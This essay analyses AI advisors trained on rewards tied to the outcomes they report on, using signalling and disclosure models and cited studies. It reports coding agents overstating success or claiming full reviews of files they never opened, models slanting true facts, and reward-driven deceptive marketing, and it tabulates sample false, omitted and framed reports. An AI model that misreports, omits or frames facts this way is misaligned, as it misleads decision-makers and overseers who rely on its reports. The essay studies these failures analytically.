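# AI advisors whose rewards depend on the outcomes they report on

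## How an advisor's reward can depend on its own report

An AI advisor has information and reports on it to a decision-maker, such as a shopper comparing sofas, a doctor unsure of a diagnosis, or a board deciding whether to launch a product. Developers shape these systems partly through reward, a score they give each output and train the system to increase. In some systems, the reward depends on what happens after the report, for example whether the shopper buys the sofa. The advisor then has a stake in the decision it informs, like a stock analyst whose bank earns fees from the companies the analyst reviews.

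A reward of this kind might teach a model to leave out awkward facts, or to slant or reword the rest, even if nobody asked for that and the model doesn't aim to do it. Whether this happens depends partly on the incentives, which can be analyzed in theory, and partly on how training affects real models and how readers respond.

### From information to reward

An advisor's information shapes its report, the report influences a decision, the decision affects an outcome, and the outcome affects the advisor's reward. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a working system with all of these links. A language model ranks sales leads, human sales specialists work from the ranking, some leads become customers within 30 days, and each month the developers retrain the model on the previous month's results. The trial covered 16.5 million leads over 160 days. A ranking is a very limited report, but it can still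 affect the results used to train the next version. A lead near the bottom presumably gets less attention, which makes it less likely to buy and so makes its low rank seem correct.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a general test for such loops. The test represents a system as a diagram in which each arrow stands for a causal effect. The system can have an incentive to influence some part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward. It can act on that incentive only if a path also leads from its own output to that part. The paper's example is a respected question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. The system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, the prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. The test shows only where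 an incentive could arise, and it assumes a system that optimises perfectly, which no trained model does.

In the sales and bankruptcy cases, the report influences people's decisions, which affect the outcome. A report can also affect the reward without changing any decision, if somebody uses it as evidence to judge the outcome. For example, if a user, or the program that grades the work in training, relies on a coding agent's summary to tell whether a job succeeded, a more favorable summary earns the agent a better grade for the same work.

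*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the delivery the user wanted had not happened. Of the claims classified in that paper, 69.3% overstated success. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs it either claimed a full review or did not mention that it had skipped files. They compared the agents' replies with logs of their actions, so the finding does not depend on guesses about intent.

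That study also doesn't establish the cause, because nobody in it varied the training reward. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the habit mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. The essay offers this explanation as a guess, based on a practitioner's daily use of models that have since been replaced.

### Rewards for accuracy, approval and outcomes

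Some rewards give the advisor no stake in the decision. An accuracy-based reward, for example, compares a stated forecast or fact with the truth. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on questions about the next day's events, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F, which a forecast cannot affect. The agent searches the web and states a probability p. A day later it receives a reward of −(p − z)², where z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An agent that answers 0.7 scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not. Its average reward is highest when it states the probability it actually believes.

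An approval-based reward comes from a reader's rating of the report, usually before anyone knows the consequences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses and mark the better one, and training makes similar responses more common. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) point out in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that such a system maximises how helpful it seems during the conversation, which may differ from how helpful the advice turns out to be. It can therefore receive too much reward for being convincing. They construct a numerical example in which the advisor gives only accurate information but a rational user gains nothing from it.

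An outcome-linked reward depends on what happens after people read the report. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used clicks to train Meta's ad-writing model. They collected past ads that differed only in their text, trained a second model to predict which version drew more clicks, and used its predictions as the reward. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those who had the new model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose model was trained only to imitate well-written ads. A click is a small decision, and this reward does not measure whether people were glad they made it.

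A reward for accuracy becomes a reward for outcomes when the forecast can affect the event, as when a company goes bankrupt because a trusted system predicted it would.

### What training reinforces

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response y to a prompt x, the training program assigns it a reward r(x, y), and an update makes high-reward responses more probable. Over many rounds this raises the expected reward, E[r(x, y)]. Developers often subtract penalties for unwanted behavior. Jiang and colleagues penalized drifting too far from the original model. They also penalized length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The formula doesn't measure whether the reader came away with a true picture unless somebody adds a term for it. The reward is also for the whole response, so training can credit or blame words for a result they did not cause, as Feng, Goodman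 and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. A sentence that tends to precede reward becomes more common whether or not it is true.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, used a closely related method. He built 190,000 pairs of sales replies and trained a model to favour the reply in each pair that came before a stated wish to buy, a booking or a lead over the one that came before the customer stalled or left. He also trained the model to make no claim that was absent from the shop's catalogue, which guards against invented features but does not require the model to mention drawbacks.

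None of this requires the model to intend to mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls misleading output behavioural deception when it arises as a side effect of training, and strategic deception when the system selects it to advance a goal. The text may be identical in both cases. But intention can't be ruled out either. OpenAI found that, over the course of some reinforcement-learning runs, its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were rewarded and graded.

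### One project, five faulty reports

Suppose a company has tried a new booking system at two branches. Bookings rose 12% at the first, but the system lost 8% of bookings at the second. A faithful report gives both figures plainly. An advisor that gains if the company launches the system could depart from a faithful report in several ways.

| Fault | What the board reads |
|---|---|
| False statement | Bookings rose 12% at the first branch, and the system lost none at the second. |
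| Omission | Bookings rose 12% at the first branch. |
| Framing | Bookings jumped by 12% at the first branch, and at the second the system safely handled 92% of them. |
| Vagueness | Bookings rose at the first branch, and the system lost some at the second. |
| Failure to investigate | Bookings rose 12% at the first branch. |

Framing changes the decision through wording, order or emphasis while the facts stay the same. For example, "92% handled" and "8% lost" describe the same result. Vagueness leaves out the figures the board needs to weigh the gain against the loss. The omission and the failure to investigate are worded identically, but the advisor had the second branch's figures in the first case and never looked them up in the second. Because a reader cannot tell the two apart from the text, Smyth and colleagues worked from logs of what their agents opened. If the advisor had failed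 to investigate but said it reviewed both branches, it would also have made a false statement.

A fact-checker would catch an advisor's false statements but not its selective reporting, which can consist entirely of true sentences. An advisor reports selectively when it conveys some relevant facts and not others in a way that favours a rewarded decision. Researchers have mostly tested for falsehood. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models and found that all of them covered fabrication, nine covered omission, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

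A later benchmark, *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), does measure reports that are true but slanted. *JANUS* gave models three facts in favour of a choice and three against, and compared a neutral summary with one written for an institution that wanted, say, more enrolments. The models hardly changed which facts they included, but they moved the favourable ones forward and used language that suited the institution. Calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" would count as such language. Since the goal came from an instruction, the result shows that models will slant true facts when given a reason to, but not that a reward teaches them to do so.

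### The launch decision

In a simple example of this incentive, a board must decide whether to launch a project that is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. The company gains 1 unit if it launches a good project, loses 1 if it launches a bad one, and gains nothing if it doesn't launch. If the board believes the project is good with probability q, the expected value of launching is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the board launches when q is at least 0.5. The advisor can find out whether the project is good, but it earns a reward of 1 if the board launches and 0 otherwise, whatever the project's quality.

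If the advisor makes no report, the board's estimate stays at 0.3, so the board never launches and the advisor earns nothing. If the advisor always reports faithfully, the board launches only the good projects. The advisor and the company then each earn 0.3 on average, which is the most the company can earn. Both therefore prefer faithful reports to silence. Their interests conflict over bad projects, because the advisor earns 1 and the company loses 1 when one is launched.

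If the board knows all these numbers, including how the advisor earns its reward, the advisor cannot get more than 0.3 from it by always recommending a launch. A recommendation that never varies carries no information, so it leaves the board at 0.3. Whether the advisor can do better another way depends on whether the board can check what the advisor tells it and on who chooses what to investigate.

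### The argument in five premises

If five premises all hold, real advisors' reports will be biased towards the rewarded decision, and decision-makers will choose worse than they would have with a faithful report. Each premise can be disputed.

1. *The advisor's reward depends on an outcome.* Immorlica and colleagues model the payoff of an AI consultant as a function of its conversation and the facts, on the ground that a deployed system seldom sees what its user went on to do. That fits a chatbot trained on ratings. It does not fit the model in *SalesLoop* or Meta's ad writer.

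2. *The report affects that outcome, or somebody's measurement of it.* Often the outcome is already fixed. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, rewarded an agent for giving a high rank to the item that a past customer had bought, and no new answer can alter an old purchase (though the answers of the agent then in service may have helped to bring it about).

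3. *The rewarded outcome and the decision-maker's interest sometimes diverge.* A developer can try to make them coincide, as Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, did by training an advisor on the value of the expert's final decision, less the cost of dealing with the advice.

4. *Training finds tilted reports and reinforces them.* It may push reporting in no steady direction. Feng and colleagues repeated one training procedure 20 times, and the share of failures that the model admitted ended anywhere between 26% and 90%, higher than at the start in half the runs and lower in the other half. Their reward was for solving the problem, however, so an admission could not change it. Where the audience's response was the thing being optimised, in the simulations of El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.

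5. *The decision-maker does not fully correct for the tilt.* A board that understands its advisor's incentive can discount good news and treat silence as bad news. To do so it has to know what the reward was, and the developer may never have told anyone.

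## What a biased advisor can credibly say

If the board in the launch example cannot check what the advisor tells it, the advisor gains by calling every project good, so the board ignores the recommendation and never launches. The advisor deceives nobody, but both sides do worse than they would if it reported honestly.

Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. The advisor gives up nothing by sending a message, the message binds no one, and the reader cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts it with verifiable disclosure, in which the advisor can withhold facts but cannot lie.

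The launch advisor gains from a launch whatever the facts are. Many rewards are less one-sided, and an advisor that loses something from a bad decision has some reason to share what it knows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such an advisor can convey.

### Why only coarse reports survive

Suppose the board must decide what share y of the company's branches will get the booking system. Only the advisor knows the best share, x, and the board considers every value of x between 0 and 1 equally likely. The board's payoff is −(y−x)², so it loses the square of its error. The advisor's payoff is −(y−x−b)², which is highest when the board chooses x + b. If b is 0.05, that is 5 percentage points more of the branches than is best for the board.

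A developer could easily create this payoff by accident. Suppose the advisor's reward is the board's own payoff plus a commission of 2b for each unit of y. The total, −(y−x)² + 2by, differs from −(y−x−b)² only by terms that don't contain y, so both rank the board's possible decisions in the same order. A commission of 0.1 per unit gives a bias of 0.05.

If the board takes the report at face value, the advisor does better by reporting x + b than by reporting the true state x. A board that knows b can subtract it, but then the advisor does better by reporting x + 2b. The same problem arises with any code that lets the board work out x, because the advisor can always send the message meant for a state b higher. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

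Vaguer reports can survive, because they leave no room for a small exaggeration. Suppose the advisor's reports lead the board to either of two decisions, y₁ or a higher one, y₂. The advisor prefers whichever is closer to x + b, so it switches between them at the state where x + b is exactly halfway, which is x = (y₁ + y₂)/2 − b. Only states below that point lead to y₁. Since the board chooses the average of the states a report could have come from, y₁ can't lie above the switching point:

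y₁ ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 − b, and therefore y₂ − y₁ ≥ 2b.

Only a limited number of decisions fit between 0 and 1 if they must all be at least 2b apart. The advisor's reports can therefore only narrow x down to one of a limited number of intervals.

The same reasoning fixes the lengths of the intervals. Call the boundaries a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N = 1. When a report places x in an interval, the board chooses the midpoint. At a boundary aᵢ the advisor must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, so aᵢ + b lies halfway between them:

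aᵢ + b = (aᵢ₋₁ + 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/4.

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Reports that favour a small roll-out can be fairly precise because they go against the advisor's interest, while reports that favour a large one have to be vague.

If the first interval has length L, the N intervals add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so N intervals fit only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. With b = 1/20, three intervals give 0.6 and fit, while four give 1.2 and do not. The first of the three has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the others have lengths of about 0.333 and 0.533. Equilibria with fewer intervals exist as well:

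| Intervals | Boundaries | Board's decisions | Board's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 or 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733 | 0.016 |

At the upper boundary of the three-interval case, x is 0.467 and the advisor would like a decision of 0.517, halfway between 0.3 and 0.733.

Communication breaks down quickly as the bias grows. An equilibrium with three intervals exists only if b is below 1/12, and one with two intervals only if b is below 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, only the one-interval "babbling" equilibrium remains, in which reports carry no information and the board always chooses 0.5. At b = 1/4, the advisor and the board still both want a larger roll-out when x is higher, but unchecked reports can't convey any information about x.

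Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions about payoffs and beliefs. The theorem is correct, but the original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under further conditions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the advisor learns x, and that in this equilibrium the decision-maker does better the closer the two sides' interests are.

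### What correction costs

Premise 5 of the argument was that the decision-maker does not fully correct for the tilt. In this model, the board does. Its decision after each report equals the average of x given that report, so on average it does not install the system in too many branches, and the advisor gains nothing from its bias. But the board still chooses worse than it would with a faithful report, because it no longer learns x precisely. The argument's conclusion about bad decisions therefore does not depend on premise 5.

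The advisor loses too. Its average loss exceeds the board's by b² and is about 0.018 with three intervals. Under full honesty, the advisor would lose only 0.0025 and the board nothing. Both would therefore choose honesty in advance, but the advisor cannot commit to it, and once it knows x it gains by exaggerating.

The board would also do better to let the advisor choose y. The advisor would pick x + b, giving the board a loss of b² = 0.0025, about a sixth of what it loses when it reads the reports and decides for itself. This holds only if the bias really is as small as the board thinks. But it shows that the loss from relying on reports comes mainly from the information that disappears when the board guards against the bias, and only slightly from the size of the bias.

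### An advisor that learns from reward

The model does not determine which equilibrium an advisor and a board would reach, or whether an advisor shaped by training would reach one at all. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the rational advisor with one that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Its motivating example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts and can adjust its suggestions in response to what the hosts do.

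The baseline simulation has 21 evenly spaced states between 0 and 1 and 21 messages, which mean nothing at the start. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated reward for every message in every state. In each round it observes a random state and usually sends the message with the highest estimate for that state, though it sometimes tries another. It then moves the estimate for the message it sent 5% of the way towards the reward it receives. The reader knows the algorithm's current policy, including how often it experiments, and chooses the average of the states that the message could have come from.

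When the two sides' interests are the same, the algorithm develops an informative language even if its messages carry no information at first. Suppose it sends one message slightly more often in state 0.2 than in other states. The reader's response to that message moves slightly towards 0.2. This raises the reward for sending the message in state 0.2 and lowers the reward for sending it in distant states, so the small imbalance grows. Calvano and colleagues proved that, if experimentation is rare enough, any language the algorithm settles on captures at least a minimum share of the possible surplus, where 0% corresponds to no information and 100% to full information. With 21 states the minimum is 98%, which was also the lowest score in their simulations. The minimum approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

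The algorithm did not end up fully honest in these runs, even when it started that way. A reader who knows that the algorithm sometimes sends messages at random treats each one cautiously and moves its decision towards the middle of the scale. The algorithm earns more by exaggerating to compensate, so the states near both ends come to share messages. With 19 states, for example, the least informative language that can persist gives the middle state its own message and puts the others into groups of two, three and four towards each end. When the researchers reduced the experimentation very slowly, the algorithm nearly always became fully honest.

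When the advisor is biased, the language never settles. Calvano and colleagues proved that the algorithm cannot converge to any of the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's model if the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. One reason is that an equilibrium can leave some messages unused. With b = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium of the continuous model has two intervals, and the board chooses 0.15 or 0.65. The algorithm sends any other message only in random experiments, so the board learns nothing from it and chooses 0.5. In state 0.4, that decision maximises the advisor's payoff, so the algorithm learns to send an unused message in that state and the equilibrium breaks down. Spreading each interval's report over several messages, so that all of them are used, doesn't prevent the breakdown, because small differences in how often the algorithm uses them grow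 in the same way as they do when babbling breaks down.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states permanently shared one or a few messages. Below them, nearly every state had its own message, but the assignments kept shifting in a pattern the researchers compare to an escalator. In each state, the algorithm learned to send the message used in a higher state, because that would lead to a higher decision. The lowest message eventually went unused, and the reader came to treat it as uninformative and responded to it with a decision near 0.5. The algorithm then began using that message in states near the middle.

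The advisor and the reader both earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the static model. In equilibrium, the advisor can have no profitable way to exaggerate, and only messages that report coarse intervals meet that condition. The learning algorithm always has a profitable exaggeration available, but it takes time to find one, and by the time it changes its messages, the reader has changed how it interprets them. Because of this delay, the reader still gets most of the information. Consistent with this, the advisor's payoff in the same simulations eventually fell when the researchers reduced experimentation more slowly, the same change that led to full honesty when interests were aligned.

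### Readers who can't keep up

The good result under bias depends heavily on a reader who always knows the advisor's current policy. Calvano and colleagues relax this assumption a little, showing that their results still hold if the reader has to learn the policy, as long as the reader learns so much faster than the advisor that the policy barely changes in the meantime. For a reader who learns more slowly, they only conjecture that the advisor would over-correct against habits the reader has already dropped, and that communication might collapse into babbling.

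Some readers could plausibly learn how to interpret a model's reports before the model changes. A sales team that works through thousands of ranked leads between model updates gets plenty of evidence about how often high-ranked leads become sales. A board that launches two projects a year gets too little evidence to judge the model's reports this way, particularly if the developer updates the model without telling the board.

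Suppose the delay is one version, so the board always interprets reports as if they came from the previous version of the advisor. The first version reports x, and the board learns to trust it. Training then produces a version that reports x + b, and the board chooses x + b. By the time the board has learned to subtract b, the next version reports x + 2b, and the board chooses x + b again. Because each correction comes one version late, the board's choice stays b too high. If the scale stops at 1, the advisor also reports 1 for all of the highest states, so the board can't tell them apart. Premise 5 is true of this board even though it fully understands the problem and lacks only current information.

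In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated a reader that starts with no advantage over the advisor. Both are simple reinforcement learners that update at the same rate, with six states and eleven possible decisions. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5. All of the simulations converged, and most reached an equilibrium of the static game. The advisor conveyed less information as its bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, play reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. Communication broke down above 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium with six states.

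These learners ended up with the static model's coarse reports, without the extra information that Calvano and colleagues found. The slower reader may be part of the reason. Experimentation also died away completely in these simulations, so the reader's response to an unused message could stay at whatever it last learned. Nothing forced that response to 0.5, which would give the advisor a reason to switch. Because the two studies differ in both the reader's speed and experimentation, comparing them can't show how much the reader's speed matters.

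Condorelli and Furlan's simulations weaken one part of premise 5, which is that a decision-maker seemed to need to know the advisor's reward to correct for a tilt. The reader in the simulations is never told the reward. It sees a message, makes a decision, and finds out how well the decision went, and it eventually interprets the messages about as well as a rational reader who knew b from the start. But this took about 200,000 rounds with clear feedback after each one, even on the fastest schedule tested, and few human decision-makers will get that much practice with one advisor.

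Unlike these algorithms, people who play this game in the laboratory tend to convey more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, as Condorelli and Furlan point out. That is encouraging about human advisors, but an advisor trained only on reward, with no prior habit of honesty, may not do the same.

### Readers who take reports at face value

So far, messages have had only the meaning that the reader learns to give them. Real reports use ordinary language, and some readers believe what it says. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add such readers to the model. A share c of the audience takes the report literally and chooses y = m when the report is m. The others know the advisor's incentives and work out x. The advisor cares about the audience's average decision, as an analyst might care about a stock's price.

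In the equilibrium they derive, the advisor reports

m = x + b/c.

Suppose the true value is x, the advisor wants the average decision to be x + b, and a fraction c of readers are credulous. The advisor reports x + b/c. Credulous readers choose that number, while sophisticated readers subtract b/c and choose x. The average decision is then c(x + b/c) + (1−c)x = x + b, as the advisor wants. With b = 0.05, every report is 0.2 too high if a quarter of readers are credulous, and 0.5 too high if only a tenth are. When fewer readers are credulous, the advisor has to mislead each of them more to move the average by the same amount, so teaching most of an audience to be sceptical can leave the rest worse off than before.

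Premise 5 is then true of some readers of the same report and false of others. The sophisticated readers do better than in Crawford and Sobel's model because they now learn x exactly. This is possible because the message fools the credulous readers, which directly affects the advisor's payoff. Too much exaggeration pushes their response higher than the advisor wants, so the advisor has a reason to stop at a predictable point.

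A second version of the model, in which the advisor faces a single reader who is credulous with probability c, better fits an AI advisor that earns its reward one conversation at a time. When x has no upper or lower limit, the report is again x + b/c, but the advisor no longer gets the decision it prefers. A credulous reader overshoots that decision and a sophisticated reader falls short of it, for an average loss of b²(1/c − 1). Kartik and colleagues note that the reader need not be credulous, as long as the advisor believes, perhaps wrongly, that the reader might be. For a trained model, the counterpart of that belief is how readers behaved during training. If those readers were trusting, the model may give inflated reports to a sceptical board too.

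The exact decoding works for every value of x only if x has no upper limit. That assumption is reasonable for a share price, but not for the proportion of branches that should get a booking system. When there is a limit, inflated reports reach it before x does, so the advisor sends the same top message for all the highest values of x. A sophisticated reader can still work out x when it is below some threshold.

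A penalty for misstatement affects the advisor's reports much as credulous readers do. In another of their examples, every reader is sophisticated, x can be any number from 0 upwards, and the advisor incurs a penalty of k(m−x)² for reporting m when the truth is x. Its reports then exceed x by an amount that approaches b/k as x grows. Doubling k halves that limit, and even a small penalty lets a reader who knows b and k recover x. A developer could train with such a penalty wherever it can check claims against the facts, as Tannenbaum did when he trained his sales model to make no claim absent from the catalogue. The reports would still be inflated, so anyone who took them literally would overestimate x.

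Whether readers are credulous also affects who has a reason to remove the bias. If all readers correct for it, the advisor's owner bears the loss of credibility and gains by removing the bias. Kartik and colleagues apply this to banks that advise investors about companies they also want as clients. A bank would voluntarily separate its analysts from its dealmakers if all its investors were sophisticated. If some are credulous, the bank profits from misleading them and may not separate the two unless a regulator intervenes. For the same reason, an AI developer with some credulous users may have no commercial motive to remove an outcome-linked reward.

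## Omission, choice of tests and framing

If the board can check every statement the advisor makes, perhaps because each figure links to the company's records, the advisor can no longer invent a result. It can still leave one out, choose a test that weak projects tend to pass, or word a true result so that it sounds better than it is. Under ideal conditions, a sceptical board has a strong defence against omission. It has a weaker defence against a test chosen to favour weak projects, and hardly any against wording that changes its judgment without the board noticing.

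### Why silence can count as bad news

In the launch example, suppose the board knows that the advisor has found out whether the project is good. An advisor with a good project will show the evidence, because the board will then launch. If the advisor shows nothing, the board can conclude that the project is bad, so staying silent earns the advisor no more than admitting it would.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (both 1981) make this argument about sellers who know more than their customers. It also works when quality comes in many degrees. Suppose a project's value x lies between 0 and 1, the board considers every value equally likely, and the advisor's reward rises with the board's estimate of x. If the board at first infers nothing from silence, its estimate after silence is 0.5, so the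 advisor reveals x whenever it is above 0.5. But then silence means that x is below 0.5, and the board should lower its estimate to 0.25. The advisor now gains by revealing values between 0.25 and 0.5 as well, which lowers the estimate after silence to 0.125, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends only when the advisor reveals every value above 0.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, gives a short proof that no range of values can stay hidden. If the advisor stays silent about a range of values, the board's estimate is the average of that range. The highest values in the range are above the average, so the advisor would do better to reveal them.

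This result is strong because it doesn't require the advisor to be honest. A reward that depended on the decisions of such a board would train the advisor to disclose almost everything, including most of the bad news. But the board has to know that the advisor has the evidence, and it has to be sceptical enough when the advisor doesn't present it. The act of disclosing also must not itself reduce the advisor's reward.

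### An advisor that may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information. A manager who knows nothing usually can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who knows nothing.

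Let p be the probability that the advisor has no evidence. If it does have evidence, it reveals x when x is above some threshold T and otherwise stays silent. The board then hears nothing in two situations. With probability p the advisor has no evidence, and the project's average value is 0.5. With probability (1 − p)T the advisor is hiding a value below T, and the average is T/2. The board's estimate after silence combines the two:

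[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T].

When x is exactly T, the advisor must be indifferent between revealing it and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal T. Rearranging gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √p / (1 + √p).

An advisor that has evidence half the time hides everything below about 0.41, and one that has evidence 90% of the time hides everything below about 0.24.

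| Chance that the advisor has evidence | It hides values below | How often it is silent | Share of silences that hide bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

An advisor that has evidence 99% of the time can still hide the worst 9% of projects, because the board can't be sure it has evidence on any given one. The board's estimate for the projects it hears nothing about equals their true average. But it can't tell which of these projects are unexamined and which have bad results, so it undervalues most of the unexamined ones and overvalues all of the hidden ones.

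This doubt is reasonable with current AI agents, because Smyth and colleagues found that they often leave files unopened. When an agent fails to investigate, it misses information, and it is also harder to tell why it didn't mention something.

Smith points out that real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent, whereas the models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price. An AI advisor rewarded separately for each report may fit that assumption better than a manager does, because it has no reputation to protect within a single report, although its earlier training may have made it habitually candid.

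### Readers who are not sceptical enough

Unravelling also fails if readers don't think hard enough about what silence means. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and the other then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed.

Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the recipient to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Recipients also acted on their beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

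In a variation on Dye's example, the advisor always knows x, but the board only partly allows for concealment. The board gives weight k to the naive view that silence means nothing, and weight 1 − k to the correct view that hidden projects average T/2. Its estimate after silence is then k × 1/2 + (1 − k) × T/2. Setting this equal to T gives a threshold of k/(1 + k), so if k is 1/2, the advisor hides the worst third of projects.

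If k is 0.1, the threshold T is 0.09, the same as for a fully sceptical board whose advisor has evidence 99% of the time. But the sceptical board's estimate after silence is right on average, while the partly naive board's estimate is T, twice the hidden projects' average value of T/2.

Feedback could correct this, as it did in the laboratory, but feedback about omissions is hard to get in practice. A board that launches a bad project learns that the project was bad. To learn how to interpret an advisor's silence, it would also have to find out what the advisor knew at the time and left out.

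### A thousand facts and one page

In these models the advisor has only one fact to disclose or withhold. A language model may read thousands of documents and then write a single page, so it has to leave out nearly everything, even if it is honest.

Suppose the advisor has 1,000 test results about the booking system, 500 of them favourable, and a page with room for ten. It picks ten favourable results at random, so each favourable result has a 2% chance of appearing. The board had thought the system equally likely to do well or badly during power cuts, and it notices that the page doesn't mention them. A bad result would always be left out, but a good one would also be left out 98% of the time, so the probability of a bad result rises only from 50% to 1/1.98, or about 50.5%. The board learns almost nothing from the omission, even though it knows exactly how the advisor picks its facts.

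The board can't learn much from the ten results on the page either. The advisor could fill the page with favourable results whether the system had 300 of them out of 1,000 or 700. If the advisor had picked ten results at random from all 1,000, the page would contain, on average, three favourable results for the weaker system and seven for the stronger one.

Limited space also gives the advisor an excuse for leaving facts out, because every fact it includes takes the place of another. In Smith's model, disclosing a value x reduces the advisor's payoff by a fixed amount c, so the advisor reveals x only if x − c is at least as high as the board's estimate after silence. If the board considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and the advisor hides those below a threshold T, that estimate is T/2. Setting T − c equal to T/2 gives T = 2c, so when c is 0.1 the advisor hides every value below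 0.2. The board can't tell whether a missing fact was damaging or just not worth the space.

If the board asks how many bookings the system lost at each branch, the advisor can't say it left the figures out for lack of space, so failing to answer becomes suspicious again. The advisor might still reply that it has no figures, which brings back the problem that Dye described. The board also can only ask about risks it has thought of.

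### Choosing a test that bad projects can pass

An advisor can also influence the board by choosing what to investigate, before there is any result to hide. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this can work even on a fully rational reader who knows why the advisor chose the test. In the paper's example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full outcome to a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, yet the prosecutor can get her to convict 60% of defendants.

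The launch example has the same numbers, since 30% of projects are good and the board needs an estimate of at least 0.5 to launch. Suppose this time that nobody knows yet whether the project is good, and the advisor designs a trial and truthfully reports its design and result.

A trial at the company's busiest branch might separate good projects from bad ones perfectly, in which case the board would launch 30% of them. Suppose that at a quieter branch every good project passes, but so does a share r of the bad ones. After a pass, the probability that the project is good is

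0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7r).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7r is at most 0.3, so r can be as high as 3/7. At that level, 60 of every 100 projects pass, 30 good and 30 bad, and the board launches all 60.

| Trial | Launches per 100 projects | Good projects launched | Bad projects launched | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3/7 of bad projects pass | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
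| Every project passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advisor doubles its reward by choosing the easier trial. The company is no better off than it would be without an advisor, even though the board received a complete and truthful report and drew the right conclusion from it.

No other trial could produce more launches. A rational board can't expect in advance that a trial will raise its estimate, so its possible estimates after the trial must average 0.3. The board launches only if its estimate is at least 0.5. If it launches with probability L, then 0.5L can't exceed 0.3, so L can't exceed 0.6.

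The best trial for the advisor leaves the board certain that a failed project is bad but exactly undecided about whether to launch one that passes. If a pass made the board more confident than it needed to be to launch, the advisor could let a few more bad projects through. One defence would be for the board to bind itself to launch only when the probability that a project is good is at least 0.9. The advisor's best trial would then pass 33.3 projects per 100, of which 30 would be good, and the company would gain 26.7. But the board would have to stick to the rule even when an advisor offered it a project with a 0.7 chance of being good.

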